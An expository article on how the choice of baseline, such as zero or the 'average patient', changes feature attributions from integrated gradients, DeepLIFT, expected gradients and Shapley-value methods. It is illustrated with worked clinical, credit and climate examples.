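# Baseline choice in feature attribution and the average patient as reference point

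## What a feature attribution is and why it needs a baseline

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides a model's prediction for one case among the inputs. Researchers have computed attributions for models that grade eye disease from photographs, score loan applications and estimate global temperature. Most methods compare the case with a single reference input, called the baseline, and changing the baseline changes the numbers even when the model and the case stay the same. In medicine, a common baseline is the "average patient", an artificial person whose every measurement equals the mean of some group. The attributions a clinician reads then depend on a comparison with this artificial person, even if no one has told the clinician.

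A predictive model is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that turns a list of inputs, called features, into an output. A feature might be a patient's age, a blood pressure reading, or a single pixel of a retinal photograph. The output for one case, such as a risk score, is the prediction, and the case itself is the explained input. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the user's question as which features mattered, and by how much. A feature attribution method returns one number per feature, which is positive if the feature pushed this prediction up and negative if it pushed it down. These numbers apply only to this prediction and don't measure how much the model relies on a feature such as age across all patients.

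### Up or down from what

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution only relative to a baseline input. Their reason is that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Someone who blames a late arrival on a cancelled train is comparing it with a day when the train ran. Attributing a prediction to features requires a similar comparison, so Sundararajan and colleagues use one baseline input to represent the absence of all the features. For an object recognition network, they propose a black image.

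The argument depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. This state is called missingness, and for most models nobody knows exactly what it should be. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that the idea of crediting participants one by one comes from game theory, where a player is either in a coalition or out of it. A model's features can't be left out in this way, because it needs a number in every field, such as age and pressure, to produce an output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) notes that one cannot remove a feature from a standard network without retraining it, so the usual practice is to simulate absence by filling in a baseline value. That value has to be a possible input, so a baseline meant to represent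 "no information" is indistinguishable from a real measurement with the same value.

Retraining is possible in principle. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe an older technique that trains a separate model on every subset of the features. With ten features that means 1,024 models, and the resulting numbers describe the whole collection, when what the clinician wanted to know about was the one model in use. (Lundberg and Lee also use "missingness" as the name of a property of methods, namely that an absent feature receives an attribution of zero. That property leaves open what absence consists of.)

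Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which a baseline of zero is misleading. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and an analyst sets the baseline to zero for every feature. A patient with a blood sugar of zero would then get an attribution of zero for blood sugar, because that value matches the baseline, even though it would be fatal.

One more definition ties the numbers to the baseline. An attribution method has the property of completeness if the attributions add up to the prediction for the explained input minus the prediction for the baseline:

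sum of attributions = f(x) − f(b)

Here f is the model, x the explained input and b the baseline. Local accuracy, efficiency and summation-to-delta are other names for completeness or for closely related properties. Both main families of methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along the line from the baseline to the explained input, while Shapley values average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be switched on. Completeness guarantees that the attributions account for the whole difference between f(x) and f(b). It doesn't help in choosing the baseline because, as Sturmfels and colleagues observe for integrated gradients, it holds for any baseline.

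### The same need in a linear model

It would be natural to suppose that all this is a complication of neural networks, and that a simple enough model explains itself. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show otherwise with the simplest model there is, a weighted sum. If the output is the sum of each feature value x_i times its weight w_i, then the difference between the outputs for x and for b is a sum of terms of the form

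w_i (x_i − b_i)

and each term is the attribution of one feature. A constant added to the score would cancel out.

Many people would instead write weight times value, w_i x_i, which is the formula above with every b_i set to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues report that practitioners regularly inspect these products to debug linear models, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes them as a natural attribution for a single case. The zero baseline is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the expression.

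An invented example shows how much attributions depend on the baseline. Suppose a risk score is 0.04 times age in years plus 0.02 times systolic blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A patient aged 70 with a pressure of 150 scores 2.8 + 3.0 = 5.8. The attributions against four baselines are as follows.

| Baseline (age, pressure) | Score of the baseline | Attribution to age | Attribution to pressure | Sum |
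|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Average patient (55, 130) | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Age-matched patient (70, 130) | 5.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Older patient (80, 130) | 5.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Pressure matters slightly more than age when the baseline is zero, and age matters more when it is the average patient. Age gets no attribution when the baseline is someone of the same age. The fatal blood sugar was hidden in the same way, but here the analyst presumably wanted that result. Age counts in the patient's favour when the baseline is an 80-year-old. All four rows are correct, and each satisfies completeness.

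The zero row may be a poor baseline because it describes a newborn with no blood pressure. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses zero by default because people typically consider it neutral. In this example, zero passes one check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, that the model's output for the baseline should be close to zero. But they also want the baseline to carry no signal, and a blood pressure of zero is a strong signal.

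What zero means also depends on the units. Suppose the hospital records pressure as mmHg above 120. The same model is now 0.04 times age, plus 0.02 times the recorded pressure, plus a constant of 2.4, and it gives every patient the same score as before. But weight times value now attributes 0.6 to pressure instead of 3.0, while the attribution to age stays at 2.8. Analysts often standardise each feature before training, which includes subtracting its mean. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that the hidden zero then becomes the mean. An analyst can therefore end up comparing every patient with the average patient without having decided to.

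Lundberg and Lee reach the average openly. Their formula for linear models, on the assumption that the features are independent, is w_i times the difference between x_i and its mean. The starting point that goes with these attributions is the score of the average case, 4.8 in the example. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's constant term there, which is right only if the weighted means of the features sum to zero.)

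A model's weights can be reported without a baseline, but they measure how much the output changes per unit of each input, rather than how much each input contributed. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model in which capital after ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The weights show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first has contributed $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000. Calculating these contributions requires a baseline, which here is having invested nothing. Zero is an obvious choice in this example, which is unusual.

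Ordinary business reporting also needs a baseline, even when it involves no learned model. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which deals with attributing changes in business measures to their components, treats the previous month or year as the natural baseline.

### Why this output and not that one

Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. An attribution therefore always explains why the model produced the first output rather than the second.

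People also seem to explain an event relative to another event that did not happen, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research in the social sciences. The question is "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody states Q. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. One can ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than Michael, and a good answer to one of these questions may be useless for another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Lipton and, through later work on attribution, to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller.

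*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could cope if they were. This dispute matters little for feature attributions, because they are calculated by comparison with a baseline. However, the reader may have had a different comparison in mind.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that whoever wants the explanation should choose the contrast deliberately. If grading software gives a student a B+, they suggest comparing the work with submissions that earned an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions. They also tested a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, which gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. When the baseline was all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the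 applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When the baseline was accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05, the same features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. The shifts are modest, but an applicant who saw only the first set of attributions would conclude that income and credit score had nothing to do with the rejection.

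Mamalakis and colleagues found a larger effect in a network that estimates global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. The network estimated 15.4°C for a simulated map of 2022. When the baseline was an all-zero map, the attributions had to account for all 15.4 degrees, and they lay mostly across the tropics and mid-latitudes. When the baseline was the average map for 1850–1880, they had to account for 1.3 degrees of warming, and the Himalayas, which had not stood out with the all-zero baseline, became one of the most important regions. When the baseline was the average map for 2070–2100, the attributions totalled −2.6 degrees and were negative across most of the globe.

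A feature attribution needs a baseline value for every feature, because two baselines with the same output can give different attributions. In the invented example, the average patient, aged 55 with a pressure of 130, scores 4.8, and so does a patient aged 70 with a pressure of 100. With the average patient as the baseline, age contributes 0.6 and pressure 0.4 to the difference between 5.8 and 4.8. With the other patient as the baseline, age contributes nothing and pressure contributes 1.0.

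Mamalakis and colleagues think the problem is milder for models that sort cases into classes, because the classes already provide a comparison, so a single uninformative baseline should be enough. That may be true for a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, but it applies less well in a clinic, where the output is often a risk on a continuous scale and it is hard to say what an uninformative patient would look like.

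### Baseline, method and model

When two people disagree about an attribution, it helps to know whether they disagree about the baseline, the method, or the model itself.

The baseline fixes the difference that needs explaining, and the method divides that difference among the features. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with a zero baseline, the five methods they compare all give the same result. The reversals in the table above therefore come from the baseline alone. With other models, the method matters too. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Mamalakis and colleagues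 warn that comparisons of methods should use the same baseline, or a difference between baselines will look like a difference between methods.

A well-chosen baseline does not show whether the model is right about the world. If the invented score gives blood pressure too much weight, an attribution of 0.4 is still a correct account of the score. The attributions may not reveal the fault, because a strange result can come from the model or from the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that reliably told the two apart. Accurate prediction does not show that the model is right either. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast a small chaotic system whose equations are fully known, so they could compute the correct attributions from the equations. The network's forecasts were nearly perfect, yet its attributions could differ most from the correct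 ones where its forecasts were best.

A clinician's most tempting mistake is probably to read an attribution as the effect of a treatment. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold. The 0.4 for pressure means that the score would fall by 0.4 if someone typed 130 instead of 150 into the pressure field. Learning what would happen to the patient on a drug that lowered the pressure to 130 would require a clinical trial.

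## How the baseline enters gradient-based methods

In a weighted sum like the invented risk score, an extra year of age adds 0.04 for every patient. In a neural network, the effect of an extra year can depend on how old the patient already is and on every other feature. The gradient at a given input has one slope per feature, which is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, so they take little extra computation, and they need no baseline. The slope could replace the weight in the linear formula, weight times difference from the baseline, but it may not stay the same between the baseline and the input.

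A network's output often saturates, meaning that it levels off once a feature is large enough, and the slope there is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the explained input is 2, the output has risen by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so an attribution based on that slope is also zero. A clinical model might respond this way to a blood marker that is already far above normal, and the marker's attribution would then be zero for the patients with the most extreme values.

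Removing features one at a time doesn't always reveal their effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes an output that depends on the sum of two inputs and levels off when the sum reaches 1. If both inputs equal 1, the output's slope with respect to each input is zero, and setting either input to zero doesn't change the output.

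### Integrated gradients, step by step

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input, instead of taking them at the explained input alone. The attribution to feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x_i at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

The number α gives a point's position on the line, from 0 at the baseline b to 1 at the explained input x. The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

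In practice, the analyst picks a baseline and a number of steps, and the computer places that many evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input. It computes the gradient at each point, averages the gradients feature by feature, and multiplies each average by x_i − b_i. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5 per cent of the exact result, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. By completeness, the attributions should add up to f(x) − f(b), and if they don't, the analyst should use more steps.

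The check works because of the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, each feature moves from b_i to x_i at a constant rate of x_i − b_i, so the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of slope times (x_i − b_i). Adding this up along the line gives the total change in the output, and each feature's share of that total is its attribution.

The product of two features, f = x_1 · x_2, is a simple model in which the baseline has more effect on the attributions than it can in a weighted sum. (Sarpong and Commey use the same function with smaller numbers.) The slope for each feature is the current value of the other. The input to be explained is (2, 3), which gives an output of 6. The line from a baseline of (0, 0) to this input runs through the points (2α, 3α), so x_1 averages 1 and x_2 averages 1.5 along it. These averages give the first row of the table, and the other rows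 are calculated in the same way.

| Baseline | f(b) | Attribution to x_1 (difference × average slope) | Attribution to x_2 (difference × average slope) | Sum | f(x) − f(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 5 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 × 1.5 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 | 6 |

Calculating the first row in 20 steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each step, would give 3.15 for each feature and a sum of 6.3, which is 5 per cent too high.

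The baseline affects these numbers through the difference x_i − b_i and the line along which the slopes are averaged. In a weighted sum the slopes are the same everywhere, so only the difference matters, and changing the baseline's age cannot affect the attribution to blood pressure. In the product, the slope for x_1 is x_2, which varies along the line. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) leaves its output at 0 and x_1 − b_1 at 2, but raises the average of x_2 from 1.5 to 2, so the attribution to x_1 rises from 3 to 4. If a clinical model combines age and pressure in a similar way, the choice of baseline age also changes the attribution to pressure that the clinician sees.

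### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms, properties that they think any attribution method should have. Sensitivity requires that if the explained input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Gradients alone fail to satisfy sensitivity because of saturation. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built. Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms, along with completeness. It also gives zero attribution to features that don't affect the model's output, equal attributions to interchangeable features with equal values, and, for a weighted sum of two models, the same weighted sum of their attributions.

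Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only methods that average gradients along some path could satisfy a core set of these axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that this claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. The theorem doesn't apply to a network, whose output can go down as well as up. The claim can be repaired by adding an axiom that no feature gets a negative attribution if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that several sets of axioms each single out integrated gradients.

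Like completeness, the other axioms hold for any baseline, so they don't help to choose one. Cost sharing didn't require this choice because its baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing, but no patient record is equivalent to zero demand.

### Features that match the baseline

In the last row of the table, x_1 gets an attribution of zero, although the output would fall from 6 to 0 if x_1 were 0. This is because x_1 equals its baseline value, so the difference is zero and the slopes have no effect. The patient's fatal blood sugar of zero got no attribution for the same reason.

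The effect is visible in images. Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a black baseline to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The attributions for a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the animal. Lundstrom and colleagues raise the same concern about a network that recognises blackbirds. If the baseline is a different colour, pixels of that colour get no attribution instead.

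One could instead give every pixel the baseline value farthest from its own, so that no pixel matches its baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such a baseline is full of information about the original picture, so it represents missing information poorly. Another remedy is to average the results from a black and a white baseline. A black pixel then gets half the attribution it would get from the white baseline alone, rather than the zero it would get from the black one.

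As with the age-matched patient, a zero attribution can be what the analyst wants. It means only that the feature does not distinguish this case from the baseline, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the feature played no part in the prediction.

A baseline can also introduce artifacts into the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The altered photograph would meet the criterion that a baseline should have a score near zero, but with it as the baseline, the attributions for a picture of an elephant would partly reflect the altered microscope.

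### Inputs along the path

The points between the baseline and the explained input may not resemble any real case. For a 70-year-old with a systolic blood pressure of 150 and a baseline of zero for both features, the point a quarter of the way from the baseline is a person aged 17.5 with a systolic pressure of 37.5. A network can compute a slope there, but no training data has shaped it. Integrated gradients gives the slopes at such off-distribution points as much weight as those near the real patient.

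The problem may be worse than equal weighting suggests. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted Inception V4's output along the line from a black image to a photograph, the score for the correct class rose early and then flattened. Most of the attribution therefore came from images close to black, which are probably the least like the training photographs.

Realistic endpoints don't guarantee realistic points in between. If a record has a yes-or-no field for diabetes, the straight line from a patient without diabetes to a patient with it passes through values between no and yes. The completeness check can't detect these unrealistic points because, as Sarpong and Commey explain, the total depends only on the two endpoints, while the split among features depends on the path. They describe methods that use curved paths for this reason. One method for images starts from a heavily blurred copy and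 gradually sharpens it. Another uses the gradients along the way to choose the path, but no longer treats interchangeable features alike.

The path can also make attributions change abruptly. Suppose a triage score is the larger of two organ scores, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole triage score to the first organ for a patient with scores of 1.01 and 1, but to the second organ for a patient with scores of 1 and 1.01. At exactly (1, 1), the attribution does not exist because the slope is undefined along the whole path, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which integrated gradients can be this sensitive to tiny changes in the input.

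### The same zero in shifted data

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when the coding of the data changes but the model's behaviour does not. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, drawn in white on black, with each pixel coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift exactly. Both networks have the same weights, give the same output for corresponding images, and are 98.3 per cent accurate.

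The two networks also have identical gradients, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave them different attributions, and so did multiplying each slope by the input value. Both methods give no attribution to a pixel whose value is zero. Zero is black in the original coding, so the background gets none, and white in the shifted coding, so the fully white strokes of the digit get none.

When Kindermans and colleagues set every baseline pixel to the lowest value in the data, the attributions stayed the same, since the lowest value means black in both codings. But when they added a faint chequered pattern to every image and again cancelled it inside the network, the pattern appeared in the attributions even with this baseline. In a last experiment, they designed the added pattern so that the explanation for a digit showed a hand-drawn cat.

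Kindermans and colleagues conclude that many of these methods are unreliable. The results also fit a narrower conclusion, that a baseline fails when it is defined as a number, such as zero, instead of as what that number represents, such as a black image. If the analyst shifts the baseline together with the data, x_i − b_i and the slopes stay the same, and so do the attributions from integrated gradients. The invented risk score had the same problem when the hospital recorded blood pressure as mmHg above 120. This is a practical risk because analysts routinely recode data. Kindermans and colleagues point out that anyone would notice a cat in a picture of a digit, but a similar distortion in audio or text could go unnoticed.

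### Baselines built into the method

Several methods have a built-in baseline that the analyst does not choose. The simplest is gradient times input, which multiplies the model's slope for each feature, measured at the explained input, by that feature's value. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that this is a first-order approximation around a baseline of zero, which treats the model as a straight line between zero and the input. Gradient times input is also the same as integrated gradients from zero with a single step. In the product example, it attributes 6 to each of x_1 and x_2, for a total of 12, although the output is 6.

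Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output and works back through the network one layer at a time. At each unit, it divides the amount that has arrived among the unit's inputs, in proportion to weight times value, until it reaches the features. The total at each layer is meant to equal the output, with nothing subtracted, so the method makes no explicit comparison with a baseline. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version gives the same result as gradient times input when the network uses only rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues trace the method's failure in their shifted data to its zero reference point.

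This built-in zero is still in use. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends gradient times input as a way to compute the propagation rule for linear layers, because it avoids dividing by numbers close to zero. For text, a zero baseline may be less arbitrary than it looks. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers. No word's list is all zeros, but Sundararajan and colleagues observe that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so a list of zeros roughly represents an unimportant word. This reasoning doesn't apply to blood pressure, and with gradient times input, an analyst who wants a different baseline for it has to recode the data.

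DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, uses an explicit baseline called the "reference". The analyst runs the network once on the reference and records the activation of every unit, then runs it on the input being explained. For each unit, DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input, uses this ratio in place of the slope, and chains the ratios back to the features. In the saturation example, the output rises by 1 while the input rises by 2, so the ratio is 1/2 and the attribution is 1, as with integrated gradients. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds.

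DeepLIFT's shortcut can produce different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a small example. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's attributions are usually close to those of integrated gradients, but that it loses completeness in networks that multiply signals together, the simplest case being x_1 · x_2.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used the black background. For DNA, they tried a reference that was 0.3 A, 0.2 C, 0.2 G and 0.3 T at every position, the frequencies of the letters in their simulated background sequences. No real sequence looks like that, since each position holds one letter. They also shuffled the letters of each sequence many times and averaged the results over the shuffled versions.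 Both methods gave sensible results.

### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients applies the same idea to integrated gradients. The analyst chooses a distribution D of baselines, usually a dataset, and computes

EG_i = average of (x_i − b_i) × [∂f/∂x_i at the point b + α(x − b)]

where the average runs over baselines b drawn from D and over values of α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Each draw thus picks a random case and a random point on the line from that case to the explained input. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

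Averaging the three rows of the product example with equal weight gives 1.67 for x_1 and 4 for x_2. The sum is 5.67, which equals 6 minus the average baseline output of 0.33. The feature x_1 no longer gets zero, because it matches only one of the three baselines. This is the main benefit of averaging, which Sturmfels and colleagues present as a way to avoid blindness to any one colour. Expected gradients takes more computation than integrated gradients because it needs more samples before the attributions add up to the correct total.

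The benefit of averaging over baselines is smaller for simple models. In a weighted sum the slope is always w_i, so the average attribution is w_i times the difference between x_i and the mean of the baselines. A single mean baseline gives the same result, so a patient whose blood pressure equals the mean still gets an attribution of zero for it. Although every baseline is now a real case, the points on the path between two real cases may still be unlike anything in the data.

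The analyst also has to choose D. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this simply postpones the problem of choosing a baseline. They compare random noise with samples from the training data, and the reason they give for preferring the training data is that supervised learning already assumes new cases come from the same distribution. But this doesn't settle the choice in a hospital, where a dataset of blood donors and a dataset of intensive-care patients can produce different attributions for the same person. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the axioms from single baselines to distributions, but these still take the distribution as given.

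In *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that expected gradients weights all sampled baselines equally, although some suit a given input better than others. Their method computes integrated gradients separately for each baseline and ranks the pixels by attribution. It then masks pixels from the top of each ranking until the model's output falls to half, and counts the pixels masked. Each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count. If one baseline's ranking halves the output after 100 pixels and another's after 300, the first gets three times the weight. The final attributions are the weighted average of the integrated gradients, and they add up to f(x) minus the weighted average of the baseline outputs.

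Tran and colleagues compared this with expected gradients on six image classifiers, with five to ten baselines per image. In a deletion test, which measures how quickly the output falls as top-ranked pixels disappear, their scores were 24 to 35 per cent better. The overlap between the highest-ranked pixels and the outline of the object improved by 7 to 17 per cent, going by the averages they report. (For one network they print a gain of 15 per cent where the averages, 0.427 and 0.457, give 7.)

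The deletion result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weights already favour baselines whose pixel rankings make the output fall quickly when pixels are masked. The overlap result is more independent, but attributions score well on it if they lie on the object, whether or not the network relied on it. Masking a pixel also means replacing it with zero or some other neutral value, so the weighting procedure itself depends on a choice of baseline.

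Tran and colleagues tested only images. In a clinic, attributions for different patients would also not be directly comparable, because the weights depend on the input being explained. Two patients with the same prediction could have attributions with different totals, since each is measured against a differently weighted group.

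## How the baseline enters Shapley-value methods

Integrated gradients needs a model with informative slopes, and many clinical models have none. A decision tree, for example, splits patients at thresholds such as a certain blood pressure, so its output jumps at those thresholds and is flat everywhere else. Methods based on the Shapley value need only the model's outputs, so they work for trees too. They switch features from absent to present one at a time, whereas integrated gradients moves all the features gradually from the baseline to the patient. In Shapley-value methods, the baseline supplies the values of the features that are still absent.

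### Features that join one at a time

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group earns among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let v(S) be the profit when the group S is at work. If the employees arrive one by one, each arrival changes the profit by an amount that depends on who is already there. An employee's Shapley value is the average of this change over all the orders in which the employees could arrive. For employee i in a company of n people, it is

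φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of people in the group. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and the fraction is the share of them in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In a company of two, the formula for the first employee is

φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

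where v(∅) is the profit with nobody at work. In any order, the changes add up to the profit with everyone there minus v(∅), so the Shapley values do too.

To explain a prediction, the analyst treats the features as players and defines v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are known. When S contains every feature, v(S) is f(x). For any smaller S, the analyst has to choose what the model receives in place of the absent features, because the Shapley formula doesn't specify it. Researchers often justify the Shapley value with a theorem that it is the only division of v that satisfies a few reasonable axioms. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) object in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different definitions of v give very different attributions, so the theorem does not single out one set of numbers for a prediction.

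### One baseline, two methods

The simplest rule takes the value of every absent feature from a single baseline b. Then v(S) is the output for an input with the patient's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest, so v(∅) is f(b). Sundararajan and Najmi call this method baseline Shapley. For the product x_1 · x_2 at (2, 3) with a baseline of (1, 1), v(∅) is 1, v({1}) is 2 × 1 = 2, v({2}) is 1 × 3 = 3, and the full output is 6. The Shapley values are therefore 2 and 3, and integrated gradients gives the same values. The two methods agree for any product of two features, but they differ for many other functions even with the same baseline.

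One is min(x_1, x_2), the smaller of two inputs, for which integrated gradients gave 1 and 0 and the Shapley value ½ each, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). A score for fitness for surgery might work like this if the weaker of heart and lungs limits it. On the straight line from the baseline, the inputs are (α, 3α), so x_1 is always the smaller one and only its slope is above zero. For the Shapley value, switching on either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, and whichever feature comes second raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so they share the credit equally. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at (5, 1), but their own formula gives ½ each there as well.)

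Both results describe the function correctly. Raising x_2 above 3 would not improve the score, which favours giving it no credit, but returning x_2 to 0 would reduce the score to 0, which favours an even split.

The results differ because the methods take different routes from the baseline to the patient. Integrated gradients changes all the features together, while the Shapley value averages over routes that change one feature at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a connection between the two: if each feature's change is divided into many small steps and each step is treated as a separate player, the Shapley values approach integrated gradients for a smooth function.

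Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, regard the straight-line path as a shortcut that can make the attributions to individual features inaccurate. They average integrated gradients over baselines that already contain some of the input's own values, to get closer to the Shapley value. This improves accuracy only if the Shapley value is the right answer, and the examples are mixed. For the cube of x_1 + x_2 at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the first result a bit more principled. The Shapley value does better on the triage score that made the integrated gradients attribution jump from one organ to the other. With organ scores of 1.01 and 1, the Shapley values are 0.51 and 0.50,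 and they barely change if the two scores are swapped.

### Background datasets and matching cases

Any single baseline can be hard to defend, so analysts often take values for the absent features from a background dataset, such as a sample of past patients. For each person in the dataset, the method combines the explained patient's values for the features in S with that person's values for the rest, and runs the model on the result. The average of these outputs is v(S). This is the marginal rule, which many researchers call interventional. Under it, v(∅) is the average prediction over the background dataset. The attributions equal the average of the baseline Shapley values computed with each background person as the baseline, much as expected gradients averages integrated gradients.

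The marginal rule takes all the absent values from the same person, which can affect even v(∅). In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two yes-or-no features are both 0 for half the people and both 1 for the other half, and the model multiplies them. Its average output over real people is 0.5, but it would be 0.25 if the analyst drew each feature from a different person.

The marginal rule assigns little credit to a patient's common characteristics. Suppose a score adds two findings, each worth 1 point, and the patient has both. If 90 per cent of the background dataset has the first finding and 10 per cent has the second, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count an equivalent case as a failure, because the attributions differ even though the model treats the two features alike and the patient has the same value for both. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature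 relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the value farther from its average contributes more to the output's deviation from the average. That is a good reply as long as whoever reads the attributions knows that they compare the patient with an average.

The conditional rule sets v(S) to the average prediction over people who share the patient's values for the features in S, so the absent features take values that occur alongside the known ones. If only age is known and the patient is 70, v(S) is the average prediction for 70-year-olds. When no features are known, everyone matches, so v(∅) is the average prediction over the whole dataset, as it is under the marginal rule. Marginal and conditional attributions for a patient therefore always have the same total, and a completeness check can't distinguish them.

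The invented risk score, 0.04 times age plus 0.02 times systolic pressure, shows how much the choice can matter. The patient is again 70 with a pressure of 150, and the population averages are 55 and 130. In this example, people 10 years older than average have pressures 5 mmHg above average, and people with pressures 10 mmHg above average are 5 years older than average.

| Known features | v(S), marginal rule | v(S), conditional rule |
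|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Age only | 2.8 + 2.6 = 5.4 | 2.8 + 2.75 = 5.55 |
| Pressure only | 2.2 + 3.0 = 5.2 | 2.6 + 3.0 = 5.6 |
| Both | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| **Attribution to age** | **0.6** | **0.475** |
| **Attribution to pressure** | **0.4** | **0.525** |

The ranking reverses even though the model, the patient and the population are the same. Under the conditional rule, learning that the pressure is high also suggests that the patient is older than average, so pressure receives some of the credit for age. Baseline Shapley with the average patient as the baseline gives the same values as the marginal column because the score is a weighted sum. In other models, the prediction for the average patient can differ from the average prediction.

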